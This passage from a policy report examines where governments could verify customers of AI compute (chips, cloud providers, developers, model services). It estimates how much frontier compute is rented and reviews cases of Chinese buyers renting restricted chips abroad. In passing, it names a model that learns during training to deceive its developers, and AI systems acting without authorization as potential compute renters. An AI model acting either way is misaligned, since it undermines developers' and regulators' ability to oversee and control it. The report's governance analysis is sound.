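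They propose writing the limits into the rules, which could restrict which controls the government may use, what information it may request and whom it may cover. Judicial review, public reports, an inspector general and protection for whistleblowers would help enforce these limits. Baker and colleagues add that if verification tools can also shut down computing, several parties should have to approve any shutdown.

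A later Congress could change a law that listed the permitted purposes of verification, but such a law would still be harder to stretch than the American rules so far. Officials could stretch those rules because they rested on broad powers over foreign transactions and exports. Under the new law, officials would have to go back to Congress in public to add a purpose. The law would work better still if it let the government receive only names and totals above a threshold, and required a court order for the rest. Providers can cut off customers with or without such a law, but verification adds a reliable list of whom to cut off, so the safeguards should focus on protecting that list.

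If the statute limited the purposes to reporting and tracing incidents, the government could not use it to stop the 20,000-chip order, even in an emergency. Supporters of pacing would have to win that power separately, and they may prefer to ask for it at the start.

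## Choosing where to check: chips, cloud providers, developers or model services

The order for 20,000 chips involves more companies than the provider and developer that sign the contract. A chip company sold the hardware to the provider, perhaps a year earlier. The provider rents it to the developer, which decides what to train. If the model works, people use it over the internet through a model service, which the developer often runs itself. A government could check at any of these four places, and it would learn something different at each.

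Five criteria help in choosing where to check customers: how many firms must comply, what those firms can see, how precisely they can limit access, whether they can withdraw access later, and what the check misses.

### Why compute can be governed

Checks on chips and on cloud providers both assume that governments can control compute. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield give four reasons to think so. Compute is detectable, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialized chips, usually in data centers that draw a lot of power. It is excludable, because a chip is a physical object that its owner can keep others from using, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm or a model can pass on another copy. It is quantifiable, because engineers can measure how many operations a chip performs per second and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. And its supply chain is concentrated,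 with a few companies, or at some steps only one, dominating chip design, chip production and the manufacture of chipmaking machines.

AI chips also make up only about one in 400,000 of all chips produced, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance*. A rule limited to them would therefore not affect phones, cars or most office computers.

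Compute has these properties only in large amounts. Nobody would notice eight chips in an office. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield accept this, but they expect the most capable models to keep coming from a few developers for as long as more compute gives better results. A compute check can therefore keep covering the most capable models, but it will miss a given capability once that capability needs little compute.

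Heat and power use may reveal a data center, but finding out who uses it requires asking the company that runs it.

### The case for the cloud

Two months after their KYC proposal, Heim and Egan (2023) expanded on their point that renting out compute leaves a government more control than selling chips. Their comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, explains that a government can decide where a chip goes first, but not where the buyer sends it next. They argued that a few advanced chips would add little to what China already has, but that a buyer can combine chips from many small shipments into one large cluster, and by then the seller can no longer intervene. Export controls on chips therefore have to be blunt, because the sale is the only good opportunity to refuse.

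Because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, a government can wait for evidence before it restricts anyone. In 2023, Heim and Egan advised against barring all Chinese customers from large-scale cloud compute. They wanted to bar companies on the Entity List, a US list of parties that need a license to receive controlled goods, and monitor the other Chinese customers. If tests of new models revealed a serious danger, the government could quickly tighten the rules. They warned that a broad ban would push customers to clouds in less regulated countries, and the United States would lose their business and its ability to see what they were doing.

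Cutting off access doesn't recover the copies of a model that a customer has already saved, so it helps most early in a training run.

It also matters who can cut off a customer. An American provider can shut off a customer in Virginia, and Congress could pass a law requiring it to. If a Malaysian company has bought the chips and rents them out, that company controls access, and Washington can only put pressure on it. It can threaten to stop future shipments, as the November 2026 rule does, or impose sanctions, which Heim and Egan mention as the remedy for diverted chips. The US government can count on cutting off a foreign cloud's customer only if the operator cooperates or the operator's own government forces it to.

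Another argument for checking at cloud providers is that there are few of them. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, pointed out before the October 2023 executive order that only a handful of clouds mattered for AI, while the United States had more than 4,000 banks. That count left out Chinese clouds, which American regulators can't reach. The large clouds also know financial compliance well, because banks are among their most demanding customers. The newsletter warned that new duties would strengthen the large clouds against smaller rivals, but offered no solution.

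### What controls on chips can do now

Many developers use their own clusters, so they have no cloud provider to report on them, and neither do smugglers. Controls on the chips could reach both groups, but how well depends on the engineering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review from April, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development (R&D), and speculative. The table shows eight that do not depend on a cloud provider.

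| Mechanism | What it does | Ansari's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls | Restrict who may receive advanced chips | Currently deployable |
| Inspections of data centers | Let officials count chips and check records on site | Currently deployable |
| Chip registry | Tracks each chip from factory to disposal | Near-term |
| Location checks | Estimate where a chip is from how fast it answers a signal | Near-term in software |
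| On-chip metering | Counts the operations a chip performs | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches | Stop a chip whose license has run out | Requires R&D |
| Limits on chip-to-chip links | Keep chips from forming large clusters | Speculative |
| Joint approval of training runs | Starts a run only when several parties have signed | Speculative |

Of the new technical tools, location checks are the closest to being used. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Light travels about 3,000 kilometers in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that answers within that time is at most 1,500 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so they can't make a distant chip look near. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.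 Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that engineers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require companies to verify where advanced chips are, through inspections, company declarations or signals of this kind. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. The demonstration on H100s makes Foster's account easier to believe.

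The act may soon become law. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, named it as one of three chip bills likely to go into the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills.

Even so, it would not let officials recall a sold chip. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by its supporters, quotes a clause that bars reading the act as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The supporters call this a prohibition, but the quoted words only say that the act does not require one. Either way, officials would learn that a chip had moved but gain no way to stop it, and they would not learn who was using it. A Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia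 would pass a location check, because the chips are where they should be.

A meter or an off-switch on the chip would do more. In one design Ansari describes, the manufacturer spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each holds a usage allowance that falls as the chip computes. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops its part of the chip until the owner obtains a new signed license. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1 percent of the space on an H100.

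Time is a bigger problem. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the new chips, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to be in use. A program that began now would be ready between about 2032 and 2034. Other countries may also refuse to buy chips that a foreign government can turn off.

Cloud providers carry out four of Ansari's 20 mechanisms, and these are further along. Ansari rates three as deployable today: billing records, the power to cut off a customer, and classifying jobs where customers cooperate. The fourth, customer verification, is rated one step lower, as near-term, because a customer refused by one provider can split its work among several others, and providers do not yet coordinate well enough to notice.

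### Rules on developers

A cloud provider can see that a customer is renting 20,000 chips. The developer knows what it is training, what the safety tests found and whether anyone acted on the results. It also makes the decisions that a government may want to change.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the company as a whole. Their illustrative rule would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They estimate that five to ten US firms develop frontier systems, so few would have to comply. They compare this to financial regulation, where many of a bank's duties depend on its size. Drugs are regulated product by product, but an AI service, unlike a drug, can become riskier after release because its maker has grown careless.

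Part of the case for focusing on developers is that some dangers have little to do with any particular model. A developer may guard an important algorithm badly and lose it to a foreign government, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, and customer verification would not reveal either problem.

The rest of it argues against compute thresholds. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Regulators would also have to define training compute, including whether to count failed runs or the compute used to generate artificial training data, and different states might decide differently.

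The definitions matter less at a cloud provider, which doesn't have to assign each operation to a model. Failed runs and data generation both use chip-hours, which appear on the bill. The example of o1-mini is harder to answer, because if a small model can be as dangerous as a large one, a check that starts at frontier-scale compute or at $1 billion of spending will miss the small developer.

A spending trigger can miss large runs too. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the 82 million chip-hours needed for 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $250 million. A company that spent little on anything else that year would stay well under a $1 billion trigger, but its provider would see the order. Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest spending on compute as a possible trigger, and a provider's invoices could show whether a developer had crossed it.

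Developer rules depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* shows that laws and codes in California, New York and the EU have much in common. They require developers to assess dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and publish their safety plans, often partly redacted. Yet Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argues that no law or proposal requires those safety practices to be adequate to the risk, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own commitments or worked around them. That is an advocacy group's reading, but a regulator that relies on a developer's own account does need another source to check it against. Heim and colleagues saw providing that source as the main use of compute providers, and they meant their scheme to complement rules on developers, not replace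 them.

### Checks at model services

Suppose the customer with 20,000 chips is who it claims to be and trains its model responsibly. A year later, someone with a $20 subscription asks the model for help breaking into a hospital's network. The compute provider verified only the customer that trained the model, so its records on the training run contain nothing about this person.

The model service handles individual requests, so it allows finer control than any other checkpoint. It can refuse one answer, restrict or close one account, and ask for identification before it offers a capability with obvious criminal uses.

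A popular model service may have hundreds of millions of users, and requiring identification from all of them would be much more intrusive than questioning a few companies that rent clusters. It makes more sense to verify only the users who want the most dangerous capabilities. American policy already has a form of staged access for the strongest models. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary program in which developers can let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". G7 governments have also discussed a trusted-partner scheme for certain countries. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warns that this will add to fears of a gap between countries with access and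 those without.

Model services have no control over people who run a downloaded or stolen model themselves. A compute provider could catch some of these people by checking customers that rent chips for inference. Checking a model service's users also comes too late for dangers that arise inside the developer's company, such as a model that learns during training to deceive its developers.

### Mueller's objection to governing AI through compute

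Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks this whole approach is misconceived. *It's just distributed computing* (Mueller, 2025) argues that "artificial intelligence" is a label for many different machine-learning applications, all running on a worldwide system of data, computing power, networks and software. Mueller says such applications have existed since the rise of the internet and raised the same policy concerns then. He compared five proposals for governing AI with the four parts of this system and concluded that real authority over AI capabilities would require control of all four, or "total control of distributed computing".

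On this view, a check on compute alone will fail, and a check broad enough to succeed will restrict computing in general. An earlier version, Mueller's *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), adds that system-wide restrictions would hurt free expression, competition and experimentation, and that no state has authority over the whole system. Mueller would regulate particular applications instead.

A compute provider can verify a customer without defining AI, as long as it knows how many advanced chips the customer is renting. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield would apply customer verification only to direct buyers of large amounts of AI compute. This would leave out small-scale AI and all other computing, such as an online shop running on ordinary servers. The scheme can be useful without controlling AI capabilities, because even an incomplete list of large customers gives a government information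 it would otherwise lack.

Regulating applications can also be more intrusive. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs and services. A business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write both, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

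Mueller's argument about where such schemes lead is stronger. Each gap gives governments a reason to extend the scheme, from direct customers to resellers, from American clouds to foreign ones, and from rented chips to owned ones. A government that wanted to halt large training runs everywhere would need nearly all of these extensions and the cooperation of its rivals. The Internet Governance Project, Mueller's group, argues that this cooperation is harder to get than any verification technology. This is therefore a strong objection to a worldwide pause but a weak one to a register of the largest cloud customers. Designers can treat it as a reason to fix the scheme's purpose in law and accept some gaps.

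### When the cloud is the better place

| | Chips | Cloud providers | Developers | Model services |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms that must comply | A few chip companies, plus exporters | A handful of large clouds, plus smaller ones and resellers | Five to ten in the United States | Frontier developers, plus others that host models |
| What they can see | The first buyer, and perhaps the chip's location | Who the customer is, and its chips and hours | Purpose, methods and test results | Users, requests and answers |
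| How precisely they can limit access | By buyer and shipment | By customer and number of chips | By project or model | By user and request |
| Whether they can withdraw it | Not after the sale, with today's chips | Yes, except for results already saved | Yes, unless the model is already public or stolen | Yes, for each account |
| What escapes | Smuggled chips, and tenants of lawful buyers | Owned clusters, and clouds beyond the law's reach | Developers that are hidden, foreign or below the trigger | Downloaded and stolen models, and a developer's internal use |

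The cloud is the best place for a check when the government wants to know who has a large amount of compute, the developers it worries about rent that compute, and the provider has to obey the government's orders. It is also the only one of the four places where a government could use existing equipment to stop a training run by a developer it had never heard of.

Heim and colleagues would treat a developer that owns its chips as its own compute provider. The developer would then be reporting on itself, so a regulator would need inspections or chip records to check the report. For careless safety work or misuse of a finished model, the main duties belong with developers and model services, and the compute provider can only supply supporting evidence.

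For the few well-known frontier developers, a government should start with rules on the developers themselves, because customer verification would mostly confirm identities it already knows. Verification by cloud providers is more valuable for finding developers the government doesn't know about, and for checking known developers' accounts of how much compute they have rented.

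## Testing the premise that frontier models are trained on rented compute

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, while Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI mostly use their parent companies' chips. At the end of 2025, the two groups had about the same total capacity, so a check on tenants would have covered roughly half of the compute these five developers used.

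### Who uses whose chips

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the total compute each developer used for research, training and inference in December 2025. Compute is measured in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with that of an H100. The figures in brackets are 90 percent ranges. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because neither parent company publishes how many of its chips its lab uses.

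| Developer | Main arrangement | Main suppliers by 2026 | H100-equivalents, December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Rents | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave; also Amazon and Google | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) |
| Google DeepMind | In-house | Google | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) |
| Anthropic | Rents | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and CoreWeave | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) |
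| Meta Superintelligence Labs | In-house, some rented | Meta; also CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) |
| SpaceXAI | In-house, some rented | SpaceX; also Oracle | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) |

OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025, and its next sites are much larger. It has leased an entire 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). The lease runs for 20 years, and Nvidia will help finance the first half of the site and supply its chips (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*). In June, when the deal was close, Hsiao (2026) described it in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* as completing OpenAI's shift from building compute to renting it.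 But the campus lease doesn't settle who will own the chips, which affects who has to verify customers.

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus shows that the company relies heavily on rented compute. An amended version lists the minimum sums that Anthropic owes its three cloud suppliers whether or not it uses the capacity: Microsoft is due $44.9 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Google $121.3 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It has also signed for up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX's capacity through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In the first half of 2026, it spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

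Most of this rented compute goes into making models. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute bill for the same six months at $8.9 billion, with less than a third going to serving customers.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, initially rented compute, training its Grok 2 model on 20,000 H100s at Oracle in 2024. It then built the Colossus campuses near Memphis, which now belong to its parent, SpaceX. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. It also signed a deal to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October for $920 million a month, according to Epoch AI. Google agreed to rent these GPUs even though it probably owns more AI compute than any other company.

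Google DeepMind probably gets a little under half of Google's working AI chips, but the share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. Meta's lab may also get about half of its parent's chips, with much of the rest used to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. In 2025 Meta agreed to rent compute from providers including CoreWeave, for $14.2 billion, and Google, for $10 billion. Little of that compute had come online by the end of the year, when rented chips made up perhaps 9 percent of the lab's total.

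Amazon and Microsoft also have labs that develop models, but Epoch AI judges these labs much less advanced than Google's and Meta's. Neither company says how much compute its lab uses. Both own large amounts of compute, so most of what their labs use is presumably in-house.

The evidence on Chinese developers is much thinner. Epoch AI's data on large sites list Alibaba as both owner and user of a data center at Zhangbei that had the equivalent of about 130,000 H100s in January 2026. Most chips that Chinese companies own are probably in China, though some of these companies also rent abroad. Epoch AI gives no comparable figures for ByteDance, Tencent or DeepSeek, so any estimate that includes China is partly a guess.

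### What a check adds under each arrangement

A provider has the most to learn about a customer it knows only through a contract. Reflection AI, a model startup, has agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for compute. At the price Google pays, that would rent about 18,000 GPUs, or some 45,000 H100-equivalents. At the 34 percent efficiency used earlier, a cluster of that size could reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the 2023 executive order, in about 75 days. Few people outside the industry have heard of Reflection AI, so a government would learn something new from the provider's answers about the company's owners, funding and purpose.

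Google, Amazon and Microsoft are both shareholders in Anthropic and suppliers to it. They have already studied the company as investors, so an identity check would add almost nothing. Their count of the compute it uses is still useful, although a provider that has invested in its customer has a conflict of interest. A bank's ownership form wouldn't reveal that conflict, because its threshold is 25 percent. Amazon has agreed to hold no more than 12 percent of Anthropic and Google no more than 14.99 percent, unless they waive the limits, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

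These contracts do help a regulator in one way, because Anthropic can't easily move to another provider that checks its customers less closely. It can leave the three cloud agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them, and the shortest runs until 2033.

Some providers dedicate a whole site to one customer. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, serves Anthropic and held the equivalent of about 690,000 H100s in March 2026. The customer's name is public, and outsiders can estimate the capacity from company statements and satellite images. Only Amazon and Anthropic can see how heavily the chips are used and whether they are running one huge job or thousands of small ones. Because the customer is already known, verification at such a site mostly means measuring the chips' capacity and use.

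The hardest arrangement to classify is the one Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct. Anthropic leases the chips themselves instead of buying a cloud service, and houses them in dedicated buildings that other companies run. The first such site opened in 2026. Fluidstack develops and operates data centers for Anthropic, according to Global Data Center Hub. The chips come through different companies. Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips, according to KSL. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a financing company with about $35 billion of debt that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic.

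None of these companies does everything a cloud provider does. The company leasing out the chips knows how many there are and who pays for them, but it doesn't run them. The site operator could cut the power, but it works for Anthropic. A rule written for infrastructure as a service might cover neither company. To keep working as developers change their contracts, the rule should name chip lessors and site operators as well as cloud companies, and specify which of them must keep the usage records.

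### How many providers there are, and where

The five largest owners' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. These figures don't quite measure the rental market, because they include Meta, which had no cloud business. For someone designing customer verification, it is more useful to count the suppliers of the two big renters, OpenAI and Anthropic. They get nearly all their current compute from seven companies: Amazon, CoreWeave, Fluidstack, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX.

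Three of the seven, CoreWeave, Fluidstack and SpaceX, are outside the traditional cloud industry. Specialist AI clouds are growing fast, but so far the largest owners have grown faster. CoreWeave's revenue was about $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026. One customer supplied 45 percent of that and another 20 percent, and Epoch AI is almost certain that these were Microsoft and OpenAI. Verifying two customers would therefore cover about two thirds of CoreWeave's business. Microsoft would need further checks because it resells some of the capacity it rents.

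Frontier developers are also starting to rent compute from foreign providers. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, owns the chips at a site for OpenAI that Epoch AI expected to reach 250,000 H100-equivalents by December 2026 and two million by 2028. An American developer will then be renting from an Emirati provider, which would not be covered by a customer verification duty that binds only American providers.

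*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024) is the first census of GPUs in public clouds. It sorts countries into those whose public clouds offer chips suited to training, those whose chips are better suited to running models, and those with none. It counts what the big clouds list for anyone to order in each region. This makes it a good guide to where a small or unknown customer could rent, but much frontier compute is now in sites built for a single customer, which those listings never include.

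For those sites, Epoch AI's data are a better guide. They show six sites with a named user that were due to pass 500,000 H100-equivalents by late 2026, all in the United States:

| Site | Owner of the chips | Users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX | SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic |
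| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Madison, Mississippi | Amazon | Anthropic |

Of the large sites on the list, only Prometheus has no outside tenant. The list overstates how dominant renting is, because Google spreads its chips over many smaller sites and so doesn't appear on it. The underlying data also cover only about 44 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

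A site at Nusajaya in Malaysia, one of the largest outside the United States, was due to reach 490,000 H100-equivalents by October 2026. Epoch AI names neither an owner nor a user for the site's chips. A verified customer record would be more useful to a government for this site than for the one in Abilene, whose tenant is publicly known.

### An estimate of coverage

Coverage here means the share of frontier developers' compute supplied by providers that are legally separate from them, with different ultimate owners. Without the ownership condition, a parent company could put its chips in one subsidiary and its lab in another, and the two would count as provider and customer.

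The simplest estimate treats everything OpenAI and Anthropic use as rented and everything the other three use as in-house:

(1.743 + 1.190) ÷ (1.743 + 1.583 + 1.190 + 0.996 + 0.615) ≈ 48 percent.

Epoch AI's ranges imply an interval of roughly 39 to 57 percent, if its errors for the five developers are independent. The choice of assumptions matters about as much:

| Assumption | Coverage |
| --- | --- |
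| Starting estimate, end of 2025 | 48 percent |
| Add what Meta and SpaceXAI rented | About 50 percent |
| Instead, add 1 million H100-equivalents of in-house compute at Amazon, Microsoft and Chinese developers | 41 percent |
| Move the starting estimate to the end of 2026 | 55 percent |
| The same, but the law ignores leased chips that make up 40 percent of Anthropic's compute | 46 percent |

The million in the third row is an illustrative round number that shows the effect of the missing developers. The 2026 figure assumes that the two tenants quadruple their compute during the year and the other three triple theirs. These rates follow Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which projected that compute would grow about fourfold at OpenAI and Anthropic and about threefold worldwide.

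The last row shows how Anthropic Direct could reduce the scheme's coverage. Anthropic's lease payments under the plan total $125.2 billion over five years, or about $25 billion a year. Its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average roughly $35 billion a year over their terms. The two sums may not cover the same years, but leased chips could plausibly reach 40 percent of what Anthropic uses. A loose definition of "provider" would then reduce coverage by nine percentage points through this one customer.

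A reasonable working estimate is that frontier AI companies rent 40 to 60 percent of their compute. This includes inference, since the companies don't publish enough to separate out training. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. In earlier years, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

The average across five famous companies is the wrong measure of how well customer checks would find developers that a government doesn't know about. xAI began in 2023 and trained Grok 2 at Oracle the next year, before it had a large cluster of its own. Reflection AI is renting now. Two companies are a small sample, but renting is also much cheaper for a single run. Rent for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be about $250 million, while buying the chips to do it in 90 days would cost more than $1 billion, judging by the roughly $6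 billion that xAI spent on Colossus in 2024. A new developer therefore has good reason to rent first, and a provider's check would catch it at that stage.

### Developers that own their chips

The central weakness of customer verification is that a company using its own cluster has no outside provider to verify it. Meta's Prometheus cluster and the Abilene site that OpenAI rents from Oracle are about the same size, with around a million H100-equivalents each. Oracle could tell the government how much of Abilene OpenAI used last month, but nobody outside Meta could report how much of Prometheus Meta used.

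Supporters can reply that a government could require Meta to keep the records Oracle would have kept. Meta would log the team, chips, hours and stated purpose of each large job, and report jobs above a threshold to the government. This would be practical because a company that shares its chips between a frontier lab and an advertising business already has to decide how many each gets.

But the check would lose most of its customer verification, since Meta doesn't need to verify its own identity or ownership. The count of compute would also be less reliable, because an in-house log isn't checked by a second company with opposing financial interests. When Oracle bills OpenAI, Oracle wants to charge for every hour used and OpenAI wants to pay only for those hours, so each has a reason to correct the other's errors.

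The duty on owners therefore amounts to developer reporting. It is still worth imposing, but a law should state it separately, as a duty on whoever controls a large cluster, much as the 2023 executive order did.

A regulator checking such reports would find it much easier to verify a company's total computing power than how the company divides it. Epoch AI has already used chip sales and company disclosures to estimate Google's total holdings at the end of 2025 to within about 20 percent, at 4.3 to 5.9 million H100-equivalents. Outsiders can't see how Google splits this among its teams, and the upper estimate of DeepMind's share is twice the lower one. Inspectors should therefore spend more time finding out which teams use Google's chips than counting them.

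Joint ventures will make it harder to distinguish rented compute from owned compute. Meta's next large site, Hyperion, will have outside co-owners, who might formally count as a separate provider even though Meta runs everything. Hyperion would count as in-house under a test based on who controls the chips from day to day.

Customer verification misses in-house compute, which makes up roughly half of what the five developers use. But this involves only a few large companies, and in the United States a government could contact each one individually.

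## Testing whether the actors of concern rent compute at that scale

Chinese technology companies and new AI start-ups, two of the groups that worry governments, rent compute at or near frontier scale. Chinese universities, some with military ties, also rent, but most of their known orders are about a thousand times too small to train a frontier model. Terrorists, criminals and AI systems acting without authorization are not publicly known to have rented anything close to this scale of compute.

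### Universities and research institutes

The case that supporters of verification cite is small. According to a tender document from March 2024, Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan ($27,996) on an AWS account to use servers with Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, which US rules barred from export to China. It bought the account through an intermediary, Yunda Technology, as StratNews Global reported. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, which argues for mandatory verification, says the case came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement records.

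At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the university's money would buy about 9,300 chip-hours, roughly 1/9,000 of the compute needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. The true number of chip-hours is probably lower, since H100s cost more to rent in 2024. No threshold meant for frontier training would have caught this order.

A check on the account holder would probably have given AWS Yunda's name. To learn about the university, AWS would also have had to ask whom Yunda was buying for. The university did not hide its purchase, which was in a public document. But even if Yunda had answered truthfully, AWS would not have had to refuse, because renting out the chips was legal (SiliconANGLE, 2024). AWS said that it complied with all applicable US laws.

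Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organizations seeking restricted US technology or cloud services. Four named AWS as their provider, and all four went through Chinese intermediaries, according to VOA. A rule requiring providers to verify only their direct customers could have missed all four. One of the 11, a state-backed chip-design center, sought access to an AI model rather than chips. Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud* reports that it paid 600,000 yuan for an overseas AWS account to use Anthropic's Claude 3, although Anthropic does not allow customers in China.

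Reuters also found one much larger order. In March 2024 an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China sought to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each. A company in Hefei won the contract, but Reuters could not determine whose cloud it used. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so these 4,000 chips would need about seven and a half years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Their total processing performance, about 20 million, would still exceed the limit in the November 2026 rule. A check designed for export controls would therefore stop this order, even though one designed for frontier training would not.

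The clearest military case is Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the US Entity List since 2001. *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) describes five contracts for rented compute this year. Under two of them, signed in January, the university's cybersecurity school rented 16 H200s for seven months for a total of 882,700 yuan (about $124,000). The school planned to use them for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the chips ran the whole time, they would perform about a thousandth of the computation in a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

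The suppliers were little-known Chinese companies, and the records contain little information about where the servers were. If the servers were in China, no American or Malaysian cloud company had a customer to check. At this scale, buying chips is also a realistic alternative to renting them. The university also bought two H200s outright in October. At least six blacklisted universities have reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, according to a CNN report quoted in Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026).

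For these institutes, a provider would have to screen names on every order, however small, and ask resellers who their customers are.

### Chinese companies in Southeast Asia

The sums are far larger for companies. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, and that Alibaba's planned overseas spending was even larger. These budgets cover both buying and renting. The same report calls renting abroad a "crucial workaround" for Chinese developers who want to train leading models.

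Nscale, a British compute provider, has about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Tencent is to use 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia, equivalent to about 15,000 H100s, which could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in seven and a half months. The 6,000 chips are also about 30 times the limit in the November rule, whose measure counts the GB300's much higher speed on 4-bit numbers.

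China's AI start-ups appear to depend on foreign data centers too. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites The Information's finding that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas compute entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If release times depend mainly on compute, Moonshot gets at least half its compute abroad, but this inference is crude and relies on anonymous sources.

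In a direct lease such as Tencent's, the provider already knows the customer, so a check would mainly help the government. Other arrangements involve an intermediary. The Business Times also cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia. If the data center's owner had checked only its own tenant, it would have recorded Speedmatrix rather than Alibaba.

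Where a customer connects from can be an equally poor guide. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models in data centers there, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Fortune (2025). They planned to take the models back to China. To discover the connection to China, the provider would have had to ask who employed them.

Nearly all of this evidence dates from before the November rule, when Chinese companies had little legal reason to conceal who they were. As late as November 12, some were contacting data center operators to reserve Nvidia chips before Washington tightened its rules, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Now a customer can lose the contract by answering truthfully about its parent company, so Chinese customers will probably be harder to identify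 than past cases suggest.

### The Megaspeed affair

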